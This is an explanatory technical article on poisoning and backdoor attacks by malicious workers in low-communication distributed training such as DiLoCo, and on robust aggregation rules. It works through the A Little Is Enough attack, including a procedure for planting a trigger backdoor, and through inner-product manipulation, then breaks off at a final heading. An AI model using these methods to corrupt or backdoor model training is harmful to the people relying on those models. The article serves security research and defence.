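# Attacks that hide in the spread of honest updates when training synchronizes rarely

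## Accumulated updates and the rules that combine them

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, over many small steps. At each step, the training program uses a batch of data to compute a gradient, a vector that points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. An optimizer then moves the parameters in roughly the opposite direction. Large models need more computation than one machine can supply, so several workers each train a copy of the model on their own data, and the system combines the results.

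When training is shared among many workers, a malicious one can send a false update. A simple filter will throw out an update that is wildly wrong, but one that differs from the honest updates by no more than they differ from each other is much harder to filter out. The strength of such an attack therefore depends on how much the honest updates differ. That depends on how the training is organized, particularly on whether workers send updates after every step or only after hundreds.

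### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method for training language models on clusters of machines with poor connections between them. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. One round goes like this:

1. Every worker copies the shared model.
2. Each worker takes H local steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by a running record of past gradients.
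3. Each worker subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its accumulated update, which the DiLoCo literature also calls a pseudo-gradient or outer gradient.
4. The system averages the accumulated updates.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which combines the current average with a decaying total of earlier ones. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives the update rule. If g is the new average and v is the running total, the optimizer replaces v with μv + g, then uses the updated v to subtract α(μv + g) from the shared model. Douillard and colleagues settled on an outer learning rate α of 0.7 and a momentum μ of 0.9. With those values, an average g moves the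 model by 1.33g in its own round and by 7g in total once the momentum has died away. This idealized calculation assumes that later updates do not react to the displacement. A malicious worker's contribution to one average therefore keeps moving the model for many rounds.

In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters for 128 rounds of 500 local steps (H = 500), or 64,000 steps each. The resulting model had slightly lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than one trained on the same amount of data with a gradient exchange at every step (15.02 against 15.30). Other studies used fewer local steps between synchronizations. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, used H = 30 by default and trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, and Miahi and Belilovsky used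 a window of eight local steps in reinforcement learning.

In data-parallel training, the standard alternative, workers exchange gradients every few hundred milliseconds instead of every few minutes. They all compute gradients at the same parameters, so the gradients differ only because the data differ. In DiLoCo, this is true for at most the first local step of a round. After that, each worker computes gradients at slightly different parameters, and AdamW rescales the steps using that worker's own history, which Charles and colleagues note is kept from one round to the next. The accumulated update is the sum of these steps, and it is generally not the gradient of any function. Its size and its variation across workers both change with H.

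### What a malicious worker can do

Researchers call malicious workers Byzantine, after a model of arbitrary failure in distributed computing. There are n workers, of which f are malicious. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the usual assumptions. Malicious workers can send any vector. They know the rule that combines the updates, they see what the honest workers send before choosing their own vectors, and they can coordinate. They cannot alter anyone else's update, and the server that combines the updates is reliable.

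Researchers still assume a very well-informed attacker. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), for example, lets malicious workers observe every message between the server and the honest workers. A defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attack can succeed with less information. Its attacker sees only the data of the workers it controls and estimates from them how the honest updates vary. Nearly all of this work assumes that malicious workers are a minority. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) repeats the known result that robustness is generally impossible once they make up half of the workers.

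A malicious DiLoCo worker can also skip training and submit a vector of the right length, because nobody else observes its local steps. This matters most when strangers can join a run over the open internet.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single malicious worker who knows the other updates can make a plain average equal any vector U. With n workers in total, it sends nU minus the sum of the other updates. If four honest workers send 2, 3, 4 and 7 and the attacker wants an average of −10, it sends −66. Nothing in the basic DiLoCo round prevents this. Charles and colleagues clip the gradients inside each worker to keep training stable, but they do not clip the accumulated updates.

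### Four robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a method of combining updates whose result a few extreme updates cannot shift far. Such a rule needs each worker's update separately, so a system that computes only the sum would have to change to use one.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each coordinate, or model parameter, separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle of the values the workers sent for that parameter. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values, usually f at each end, and averages the rest. Some variants instead average the values closest to the median.

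*Krum*, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest other updates, and returns the update with the lowest score. The score must use only near neighbours because two malicious workers could otherwise control the result together. One would send a vector far away, which shifts the centre of all the updates, and the other would send a vector at that new centre, which gets the lowest score. Krum requires n > 2f + 2.

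*Bulyan*, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), combines both approaches. It addresses a weakness of distances in high dimensions. If a model has 150 million parameters and an update typically differs from the average by 0.001 in each, its total distance from the average is about 12.2. Changing one parameter by 1, a thousand times the usual difference, increases that distance by about 0.3 percent, which would hardly affect Krum's choice. Bulyan therefore runs Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until it has n − 2f updates. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f values nearest the median of that set. As Baruch and colleagues describe it, the rule tolerates at most (n − 3)/4 malicious workers, so tolerating even one requires seven workers in all.

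We can compare the other rules using five workers, each sending a single number as its update. The four honest workers again send 2, 3, 4 and 7, which average 4, and the fifth worker is malicious. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values.

| Malicious value | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −16.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 23.2 | 4 | 4.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 3.7 | 3 | 3.17 | 2.5 |

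The large values ruin the average but have little effect on the other rules. The attacker's value of 2.5 is well inside the honest range, and Krum returns it as the update for everybody because 2 and 3 are both so close to it.

The median and the trimmed mean do not return the attacker's number, but they also miss the honest average. Part of the error comes from the four honest numbers themselves, which are lopsided and have a median of 3.5. The rest comes from trimming. When the rule drops −100 at the bottom, it must also drop the honest 7 at the top, which lowers the result. The documentation for *ByzFL*, a current software library (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), shows the same effect with honest values 1, 4 and 7 and a malicious −4, where the trimmed mean is 2.5 instead of the honest average of 4.

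### Signal, spread and the hidden shift

Let m be the average of the honest accumulated updates in a round. Four quantities describe how far an attacker can move the combined update from m.

- The *signal* is the length of m, written |m|. It measures the progress that the honest workers agree on.
- The *spread*, written s, is the typical distance of an honest update from m. In the calculations here it is the square root of the mean squared distance.
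- The *spread-to-signal ratio* is r = s/|m|.
- The *hidden shift* is the part of a malicious update that departs from m and that the aggregation rule does not remove. Its effect appears as a gap between the rule's output and m.

In the example above, the signal is 4, the spread is about 1.9 and r is about 0.47. When Krum returns 2.5, the hidden shift is 1.5, which is less than the spread.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if the squared gap between its output and the honest average never exceeds κ times the mean squared distance of honest updates from that average. The gap is therefore at most √κ times s, the root-mean-square distance, whatever the malicious workers send. With eight workers, one of them malicious, the proven upper bounds on the gap are about 1.1s for the trimmed mean, 2.3s for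 the median and 2.6s for a slightly modified Krum. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes a similar property of most robust rules, but uses the largest honest deviation instead of the typical one.

No rule can bring the ceiling to zero. Suppose seven of the eight workers send 0 and one sends 1. The honest average is 0 if the worker that sent 1 is malicious, and 1/7 if one of the others is. The server receives the same eight numbers either way, so any answer it gives is wrong in at least one case. Allouah and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to derive a lower bound on κ of f/(n − 2f), which here means that no rule can guarantee a gap smaller than about 0.4s.

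The absolute spread limits how far an attacker can displace the result of a round. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum depends instead on r. They prove that the rule's output still points, on average, in the direction of honest progress, provided r is small enough. For eight workers with one malicious, their formula requires r below about 0.23. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, which is doubtful for accumulated updates from workers with different data.

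These two measures can move in opposite directions. Take two invented cases, with eight workers and one attacker in both:

| | Signal | Spread | r | Largest gap under the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at every step | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Accumulated update | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 43 |

From the upper row to the lower, the spread grows tenfold, which lets the attacker push the model ten times as far in one round, but r falls to a twentieth of its value. In the upper row, the push can exceed the signal and reverse training. In the lower row, more than three quarters of the honest progress remains even when the attacker pushes directly against it. Krum's guarantee holds only in the lower row. Douillard and colleagues observe that accumulated updates shrink as the workers' learning rate decays. If the signal shrinks faster than the spread, s falls while r rises.

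Which measure matters may depend on the attacker's goal. To stall training, the attacker has to cancel the signal, and r indicates whether a shift of about one spread is enough. Baruch and colleagues also consider backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Planting a backdoor requires moving certain parameters a certain distance rather than cancelling honest progress, so the absolute spread plausibly matters more.

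The absolute spread matters even for stalling. Allouah and colleagues prove that training with a robust rule and a gradient at every step reaches a point where the honest gradient is no longer than about 2√κ times the spread, but they don't guarantee anything better. As the model improves, the signal shrinks, and a hidden shift that was harmless early on can become as large as the progress that remains. Their theorem does not cover hundreds of local steps between synchronizations, where s and r may both be very different, so it leaves open which of them determines how far an attacker can steer training.

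## The A Little Is Enough attack

In 2019, Baruch and colleagues showed that malicious workers can do damage by making small changes to many parameters, and that the robust rules of the time failed to filter these changes out. Earlier research had assumed that malicious workers had to change at least one parameter by a large amount, in which case a rule that removes extreme values would be enough to stop them.

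The attack has two steps:

1. For each model parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest workers' values.
2. Every malicious worker sends μ + zσ for every parameter, where z sets the size of the shift.

Across all parameters, these shifts have a Euclidean length of z times the spread s, so an update with z = 1 is as far from the honest average as a typical honest update. Relative to the signal, the shift is z times r.

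The shift has the same sign for every parameter, regardless of which way the honest workers are moving that parameter. Some later papers, including *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, subtract zσ instead of adding it. If training raises about as many parameters as it lowers, either version is nearly at right angles to the honest progress, so it pushes the model off course more than backwards.

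In the first version of the paper, workers train locally and return their final parameters instead of gradients. All workers start the round from the same model, so their final parameters differ by exactly as much as their accumulated updates do. The attack therefore applies to DiLoCo unchanged, although none of the 2019 tests varied the number of local steps.

The attacker can estimate μ and σ from its own workers, without seeing the honest updates, only if all workers draw on similar data and it controls "a representative portion" of them. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked how large that portion must be and whether the malicious workers in the tests could see the others' data. A lone attacker in a DiLoCo run has only one update, so it would have to train extra copies of the model for H steps each to measure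 a spread.

### The largest safe z

Suppose the server looks at one parameter at a time and takes the median, or averages the values nearest the median. The attacker wants its own value to be the median. For that, a majority of the n workers must send that value or something further out. The f malicious workers all send it, so the attacker still needs k honest workers whose values happen to lie further out:

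k = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

The brackets mean rounding down. The attacker then assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution and looks for the largest z that leaves k honest workers beyond it. Those k workers look more extreme than the malicious ones, so a filter is more likely to discard them.

In the first version of the paper, z is the largest value for which Φ(z) < (n − k)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above the mean. Its example has 24 malicious workers out of 50. A majority is 26, so k = 26 − 24 = 2. Then (n − k)/n = 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

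This formula is flawed because the two outlying workers have to come from the 26 honest ones, not from all 50. The fraction should be (n − f − k)/(n − f), or 24/26, which gives z = 1.43.

The NeurIPS version seems to have corrected this. Another NeurIPS reviewer, objecting to the notation, wrote the condition with only honest workers in the denominator. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) credits the same formula to Baruch and colleagues and gets a z of about 1.06 for 11 malicious workers out of 25. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) also uses this formula. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reran the 24-of-50 case with a shift of about 1.5, which is closer to 1.43 than to 1.75. Values of z below come from the honest-only formula unless marked otherwise.

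Even with the corrected z, the attack succeeds less often than the paper's phrase "with high probability" suggests. If the 26 honest values are independent draws from a normal distribution, at least two of them exceed the mean by more than 1.43 standard deviations for about 60 percent of parameters, and by more than 1.75 for only about 28 percent. These idealized figures assume that the attacker knows μ and σ exactly. When fewer than two honest values lie beyond the threshold, the attack still moves the median, because all 24 malicious values sit on the same side, but not the full distance.

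### Runs with few workers

DiLoCo runs often have only a handful of workers, and there the formula gives the attacker very little.

| Workers | Malicious | Honest workers needed further out (k) | z, first version | z, honest workers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −0.18 |

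With one malicious worker out of eight, four of the seven honest workers would have to lie further out than the malicious value. That is more than half of them, so the malicious value would have to be on the side of the mean opposite the direction of the attack. This makes z negative, and the attacker cannot expect to control the median. *FedSECA* (2024) found the formula ineffective in practice with few participants and set z by hand to slightly more than 1, based on how much damage the attack did to an undefended system.

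Small runs can still be vulnerable, because a malicious value can shift the median without becoming the median, which is the only case the formula covers. A median depends on the order of the values, so a malicious value at one end shifts it by the same amount however extreme that value is. With eight workers and normally distributed honest values, very large malicious values move the median by an average of 0.18σ if one worker is malicious, 0.42σ if two are and 0.83σ if three are. One malicious worker can move the trimmed mean by about 0.23σ. These figures are idealized averages over many parameters and assume that honest workers are independent. Hiding gains the attacker nothing in a single round against these two rules, but it matters when the server measures distances or removes workers whose updates look strange.

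A lone attacker can do much better against Krum, which does measure distances. In a model with millions of parameters, two honest updates usually deviate from the average in unrelated directions, so the squared distance between them is about twice the squared distance from either one to the average. An update at the honest average is therefore closer to all the honest updates than they are to each other, and Krum selects it. The attacker can shift its update away from the average and keep this advantage until the update is no closer to the honest ones than they are to each other.

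With seven honest workers, the mean squared distance between two honest updates is 2.33s². The squared distance from a malicious update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)s². Krum picks the malicious update as long as its distance is smaller, which is true up to z = 1.15. So one worker out of eight could move the model by slightly more than one spread, in a setting where the median formula allows no shift. This calculation is also idealized, because it assumes that the honest updates are all equally far from the average and from each other, and that the attacker knows them. In practice some honest update will be more central than the rest, which lowers the limit on z.

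### Tests on small image models

The tests in the first version used two image-classification datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). The MNIST model had about 80,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 model about a million. Both are tiny by current standards, and the CIFAR-10 model reached only 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. Baruch and colleagues split the training data among 51 workers.

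*A Little Is Enough* first tests how large a shift does damage by having every worker add zσ to every parameter. With a plain average and no defence, the whole shift gets through.

| Accuracy (percent) | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

A shift of half a standard deviation (z = 0.5) cut the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than half. The same z did much less harm on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues explain that workers soon agree on a direction when the task is easy, which limits how far the attacker can move the model, and that they disagree more when the task is harder. So r was probably higher on CIFAR-10, though they did not measure it.

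They then compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the workers malicious and z = 1. They report each loss in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, so the remaining accuracy can be calculated from it.

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43 |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33 |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29 |
| Krum | 66% | 20 |

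The result for Krum is almost the same as the 20.9 percent in the earlier table, where every worker was malicious. We would expect this if Krum selected the malicious update in nearly every round. Even with 5 percent of workers malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

On MNIST, 12 of the 51 workers were malicious and z was 1.5. The rules ranked in the same order, with Krum worst and the plain average best.

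That z is far larger than the formula's maximum, which is 0.36 for 12 malicious workers out of 51, or 0.60 in the first version. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 to be more cautious than the 1.75 in their example, but that example had twice as many malicious workers. The MNIST test therefore shows that a shift about four times the formula's maximum still did damage, not that the formula predicts a safe shift for the median or trimmed mean.

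The choice makes more sense against Bulyan. With these numbers, Bulyan first selects 27 updates. If all 12 malicious ones are among them, only two of the 15 honest ones have to lie further out, and the formula gives a z of 1.11 (1.45 in the first version). For Krum, the distance calculation gives a limit of about 1.39 with 12 identical malicious updates, because the copies are each other's nearest neighbours, at distance zero. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum chose the malicious update even at 1.5, so the real updates must have differed somewhat from what the calculation assumes.

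### Why the plain average did best

A plain average dilutes the attack because it includes all 39 honest updates. If 12 of 51 workers shift their updates by 1.5σ, the average moves by 12/51 × 1.5σ, or about 0.35σ.

The robust rules discard updates, and this attack gets them to discard the wrong ones:

- Krum keeps one update. If it is malicious, the model moves by the full 1.5σ.
- Bulyan ends by averaging only the three values nearest the median for each parameter. If the median is a malicious value, the other two will be identical copies of it, and again the full shift gets through.
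- The version of the trimmed mean in these tests averages the 27 values nearest the median. If all the malicious values survive, they make up 12 of those 27, compared with 12 of 51 in a plain average. The honest values still dilute them, which fits with this rule doing better than Bulyan and Krum.

The plain average still isn't a good defence, since one worker can set it to anything by sending a huge update. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can have one malicious worker send a huge update, in case the server takes a plain average, and the rest send the hidden shift, in case it doesn't.

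The tests show that a robust rule has a drawback when the spread is large. Its output depends on fewer honest workers, so an attacker who gets past the filter has more influence than it would without a filter.

### Planting a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, Baruch and colleagues keep the allowed range of μ ± zσ but stop pushing every parameter the same way. Instead, the attacker trains for the backdoor within that range:

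1. It starts from the estimated honest mean.
2. It trains the model on the backdoor examples, with a penalty for moving away from the mean. The penalty for each parameter is the square of its movement divided by zσ, so it is small inside the range and grows quickly outside it.
3. It cuts any parameter that has left the range back to the nearest edge.
4. All malicious workers send the result.

A weight α balances the backdoor against the penalty. The tests used 12 malicious workers out of 51, with α and z both set to 0.2. Shifting each parameter by at most a fifth of a standard deviation was enough to plant the backdoor, because training could set the direction of each shift.

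One kind of backdoor made the model mislabel a single chosen image more than 95 percent of the time. MNIST accuracy fell by less than one point, while CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 59.6 to 57.9 percent under the trimmed mean and to about 54 percent under Krum and Bulyan.

In the other, more general kind, the attacker set a five-by-five block of pixels in the corner of an image to full brightness and trained the model to put any image with that mark into class 0. The table gives the model's accuracy on normal images and the share of marked images it put into class 0.

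| Rule | Normal, MNIST | Normal, CIFAR-10 | Marked, MNIST | Marked, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

Dilution again protected the plain average. The protection was almost complete on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor worked on 7.3 percent of marked images, below the 10 percent expected by chance with ten classes. But this protection depended on the shift being small. With z = 1 and α = 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked on every marked image under a plain average, and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6 percent.

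These backdoors would be hard to detect at the server from accuracy alone. Accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST and by up to almost eight on CIFAR-10, but someone training a new model has no earlier figure for comparison. Baruch and colleagues added the 100-category dataset CIFAR-100 in the published version, and they state in its abstract that the backdoor did reduce accuracy there.

### What the attack refutes

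One NeurIPS reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the main finding was a tautology that defences fail outside the conditions their designers assumed. The meta-review (NeurIPS, 2019) made a similar point, that some of the defeated methods may still be robust in their original setting.

This is a fair description of Krum's position. Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for a small spread-to-signal ratio, and the attack needs a large spread, so it does not contradict their proof. But the tests suggest that ordinary training on simple datasets fails to meet that condition, which makes the guarantee much less useful. The reviewer complained that the paper said too little about when the honest spread is large enough for the attack to work. We would need the same information to predict the attack's strength in DiLoCo.

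Some evidence comes from *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), in which honest workers widened the spread of their gradients by adding random noise to protect the privacy of their data. Three or six of the 15 workers were malicious, and the task was to classify pictures of clothing. Without noise or attackers, the model reached 84 to 85 percent accuracy. With the strongest noise and six attackers using A Little Is Enough, accuracy stayed well below 60 percent under all the robust rules tested, even with large batches.

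Larger batches average out some of the noise, and they helped a lot when the noise was weaker and there were three attackers. In the harder cases that were still recoverable, each worker needed batches of at least 1,000 examples to match noisy training without attackers at a batch size of about 50. But Guerraoui and colleagues found that batch size made little difference under attack when the workers added no noise. Reducing the spread seems to help mainly when most of the spread is random noise.

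A Little Is Enough also did more damage than inner-product manipulation in these experiments, and researchers still use it as a standard test. They often set z to a fixed constant, as *FedSECA* did, instead of calculating it from the number of workers. This makes results hard to compare, because a z of 1 is a modest shift when 24 of 50 workers are malicious but well beyond the formula's range when three of eight are.

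*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* argues that no rule without a memory of earlier rounds can stop the attack, because in any single round the malicious values look like honest ones. Its own method uses earlier rounds and recovered full accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The argument doesn't quite hold for the simplest form of the attack, in which all the malicious workers send identical vectors, because a server could look for duplicates. An attacker could avoid that check by adding a little noise to each copy.

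### Related tests on language models

Two 2026 papers bring the question closer to language models, but both test related attacks rather than A Little Is Enough itself. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different workers holding different layers. A malicious worker can corrupt the intermediate results it passes to other workers. One attack, which the paper says was inspired by A Little Is Enough, replaces a worker's output with its mean plus random noise, scaled by z and the output's own standard deviation. Trusted machines compare each output with a running average of earlier ones. The attack therefore has no group of honest updates to hide among, and its noise is not diluted by averaging. Across more than 75 attack set-ups of various kinds, the checks caught the most harmful attacks most reliably, while weaker ones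 sometimes got through.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, combine updates from workers that fine-tune versions of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 to classify news articles and questions, changing only a small set of added parameters. To avoid detection, the malicious workers limit how far those parameters move from the current shared model. The proposed defence looks for updates that do not fit with the rest of the group, and it improved accuracy by 1.21 percent over existing defences.

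The malicious updates in that experiment hide near the round's starting point, whereas those in A Little Is Enough hide near the honest average. The two points are close together after one local step, but after hundreds of steps the honest workers may have moved a long way. An update still near the start could then be one of the easiest to spot.

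## Inner-product manipulation

A Little Is Enough pushes the model roughly at right angles to the honest progress. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack that pushes directly against it. All the malicious workers send the same vector, −εm, where m is the honest average and ε is a positive number that the attacker chooses. If ε is 1, they send the exact reverse of the honest average, and if ε is 0.1, a reversed copy a tenth as long.

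Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker learns m by spying on the honest workers, though it could also estimate m from its own workers, as in A Little Is Enough.

The malicious update lies (1 + ε)|m| from the honest average, or (1 + ε)/r spreads. In the two invented cases used earlier, with ε = 0.1, this is about 0.28 spreads when r is 4, which is closer to the average than a typical honest update, and 5.5 spreads when r is 0.2, which is far outside the honest group. A Little Is Enough stays z spreads away whatever r is.

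### Why a small distance does not ensure progress

Suppose the true gradient is g, the aggregation rule returns A, and the server takes a small step of size γ. The model's error then changes by about −γ⟨g, A⟩, where ⟨g, A⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, the sum of their parameter-by-parameter products. If the vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, the inner product is negative and the step increases the model's error.

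A limit on the distance between A and g rules out a reversal only if the limit is smaller than the length of g. If g has length 1 and A is 1.2 away, A could point the same way with length 2.2 or the opposite way with length 0.2. For rules whose gap from the honest average is at most √κ times s, √κ times r must therefore be below 1. With one malicious worker out of eight, the bounds given earlier rule out a reversal for r below about 0.9 under the trimmed mean, but only below about 0.4 under the median or Krum.

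Xie and colleagues therefore propose a different test of robustness: the inner product of g and the rule's expected output must never be negative. They present this as a correction to earlier work on the median and Krum, but it applies better to the median, because Blanchard and colleagues had already required a positive inner product in their guarantee for Krum.

### The median theorem

The theorem covers the attacker's best case, in which honest workers have a majority of one. It assumes that all honest gradients have the same expected value g and that each parameter's value varies between honest workers with a standard deviation of at least σ. If, for every parameter j,

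|g_j| < σ / √(number of honest workers − 1)

then the attacker can make the inner product negative. With 25 workers, 12 of them malicious, there are 13 honest workers and the threshold is σ/√12, or about 0.289σ.

The proof takes one parameter at a time. For a parameter with a positive mean, it goes like this:

1. All 12 malicious workers send values below every honest value.
2. The median is the 13th of the 25 values in order, which is now the smallest honest value.
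3. The smallest of 13 numbers is always at least σ/√12 below their average. Goroncy and Rychlik (2006), in *How Deviant Can You Be?*, credit this inequality to Boyd and Hawkins, who derived it independently in 1971.
4. If the mean is less than σ/√12, the smallest honest value is therefore negative on average, and so is the median.

For a parameter with a negative mean, the malicious workers send values above all the honest ones.

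The inequality in step 3 uses the standard deviation of the 13 values the workers sent, so σ in the theorem should be defined the same way. If σ were the standard deviation of the distribution those values are drawn from, the theorem would not always hold. For example, if a gradient almost always had the same value and very rarely a huge one, σ could be large even though 13 sampled values would nearly always be identical, leaving the attacker no spread to exploit.

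Xie and colleagues illustrate the attack with five numbers. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.163, which gives a threshold of 0.115, just above their mean.

The output here is an honest worker's own value. It is exactly as far from the honest average as 0.3, but 0.3 would have moved the model in the right direction.

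The threshold of 0.289σ is very conservative. Step 3 is an equality only when 12 of the honest values are identical and the 13th is far above them. In the idealized case where honest values follow a normal distribution, the smallest of 13 is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attacker can reverse any parameter whose mean is less than 1.67σ, nearly six times the theorem's threshold. The attacker also doesn't have to reverse every parameter, because the inner product sums over all of them.

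### The Krum theorem

Against Krum, the malicious workers again gain from sending identical vectors, which count as each other's nearest neighbours.

The theorem again assumes the largest number of malicious workers that the rule allows, which for Krum is three fewer than the number of honest workers. Of the neighbours that count towards a malicious update's score, only two are then honest updates, and the rest are copies of the malicious update, which add nothing to the score. An honest update has no copies, so all its neighbours add to its score. With enough workers, the malicious updates score lower than the honest ones even though they are further from the honest average.

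The theorem has three conditions:

- Every honest update lies within |m| of the honest average.
- Any two honest updates are at least ε|m| apart.
- The number of honest workers is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The first condition means that r is at most 1, so the honest updates lie fairly close together and the attack does not always need a wide spread. With ε = 0.1, two honest updates need to be only a tenth of the signal apart, or an r of about 0.07 in a large model.

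The third condition is restrictive. It requires more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1, more than 52 for ε = 0.5 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1, with almost as many malicious workers in each case. Xie and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they give a small example that does not meet them. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, three malicious workers send −0.1, and Krum returns −0.1.

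The earlier distance calculation for Krum, under the same idealized assumptions, gives a more realistic figure. With 11 malicious workers out of 25, Krum selects a malicious copy as long as the copies are within about 3.45 spreads of the honest average. Their distance is (1 + ε)/r spreads, so with ε = 0.1 the attack works for any r above about 0.32, which means the signal can be up to about three times as long as the spread.

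### The demonstration on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using batches of 50 images, and averaged the results over ten runs. They let training make some progress, then replaced a random set of the gradients with −εm at every step, 12 when the server used the median and 11 when it used Krum.

| ε | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|
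| −10 | trains | – |
| 0 | gets stuck | – |
| 0.1 | fails | fails |
| 0.5 | – | fails |
| 1 | – | fails |
| 10 | fails | trains |

The results for the median at 10 and −10 show how much the sign matters. In both cases, the malicious values mostly lie beyond all the honest ones, so the median becomes an extreme honest value and shifts by a similar amount. Training fails when the shift goes against the gradient but continues when it goes the same way.

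The median also gets stuck when the malicious workers send only zeros. If 12 of 25 values are zero, the median is exactly zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. For a parameter whose mean is half a standard deviation from zero, 13 normally distributed values have the same sign less than 1 percent of the time. This explanation is simpler than the one Xie and colleagues suggest, which is that the attack makes the updates noisier. It also explains why ε = 0.1 is enough, since the median is the malicious value whenever at least one honest value lies on each side of it.

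A plain average would have resisted the attack with ε = 0.1 much better. Twelve updates of −0.1m and 13 honest updates average to 0.47m, so the model would still move forward at about half speed.

Krum failed at ε = 1 but not at ε = 10. The distance calculation gives this result if r was between about 0.6 and 3.2 for most of training, but nobody measured r in this experiment.

Earlier tests had missed these weaknesses because their malicious updates had the wrong size or direction. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) had 6 of 20 workers send the negative sum of the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Krum trained more slowly but reached the same accuracy, since it easily rejects a vector that long. In Yin and colleagues' test, the attacker changed the labels on its training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that this probably put malicious values on both sides of the honest ones.

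The most damaging ε thus depends on the rule. A recent version of the attack, in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), searches in every round for the multiple of m that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. Xie and colleagues criticized distance as a measure, but here maximizing it largely coincides with making the inner product negative, because the search only pushes against m.

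### How much spread a small group needs

Having 11 or 12 malicious workers out of 25 is close to the worst case. The table gives the value of r above which the attack reverses the combined update, for that case and for runs with eight workers.

| Workers | Malicious | Median | Krum, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 0.60 | not allowed |
| 25 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.2 | not allowed |
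| 8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.95 |

These figures are idealized. The Krum figures use the distance calculation, and the median figures assume that honest values are independent and normally distributed, that malicious values lie beyond all of them, and that the ratio of spread to mean is the same for every parameter. If that ratio varies, r has to be higher.

A lone attacker among eight workers could reverse the median only if the spread were almost six times the signal. Against Krum, a spread slightly smaller than the signal would be enough. Below these thresholds, the attack can still slow training because it shifts the median against the honest progress without reversing it.

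### Why the attack gets easier near convergence

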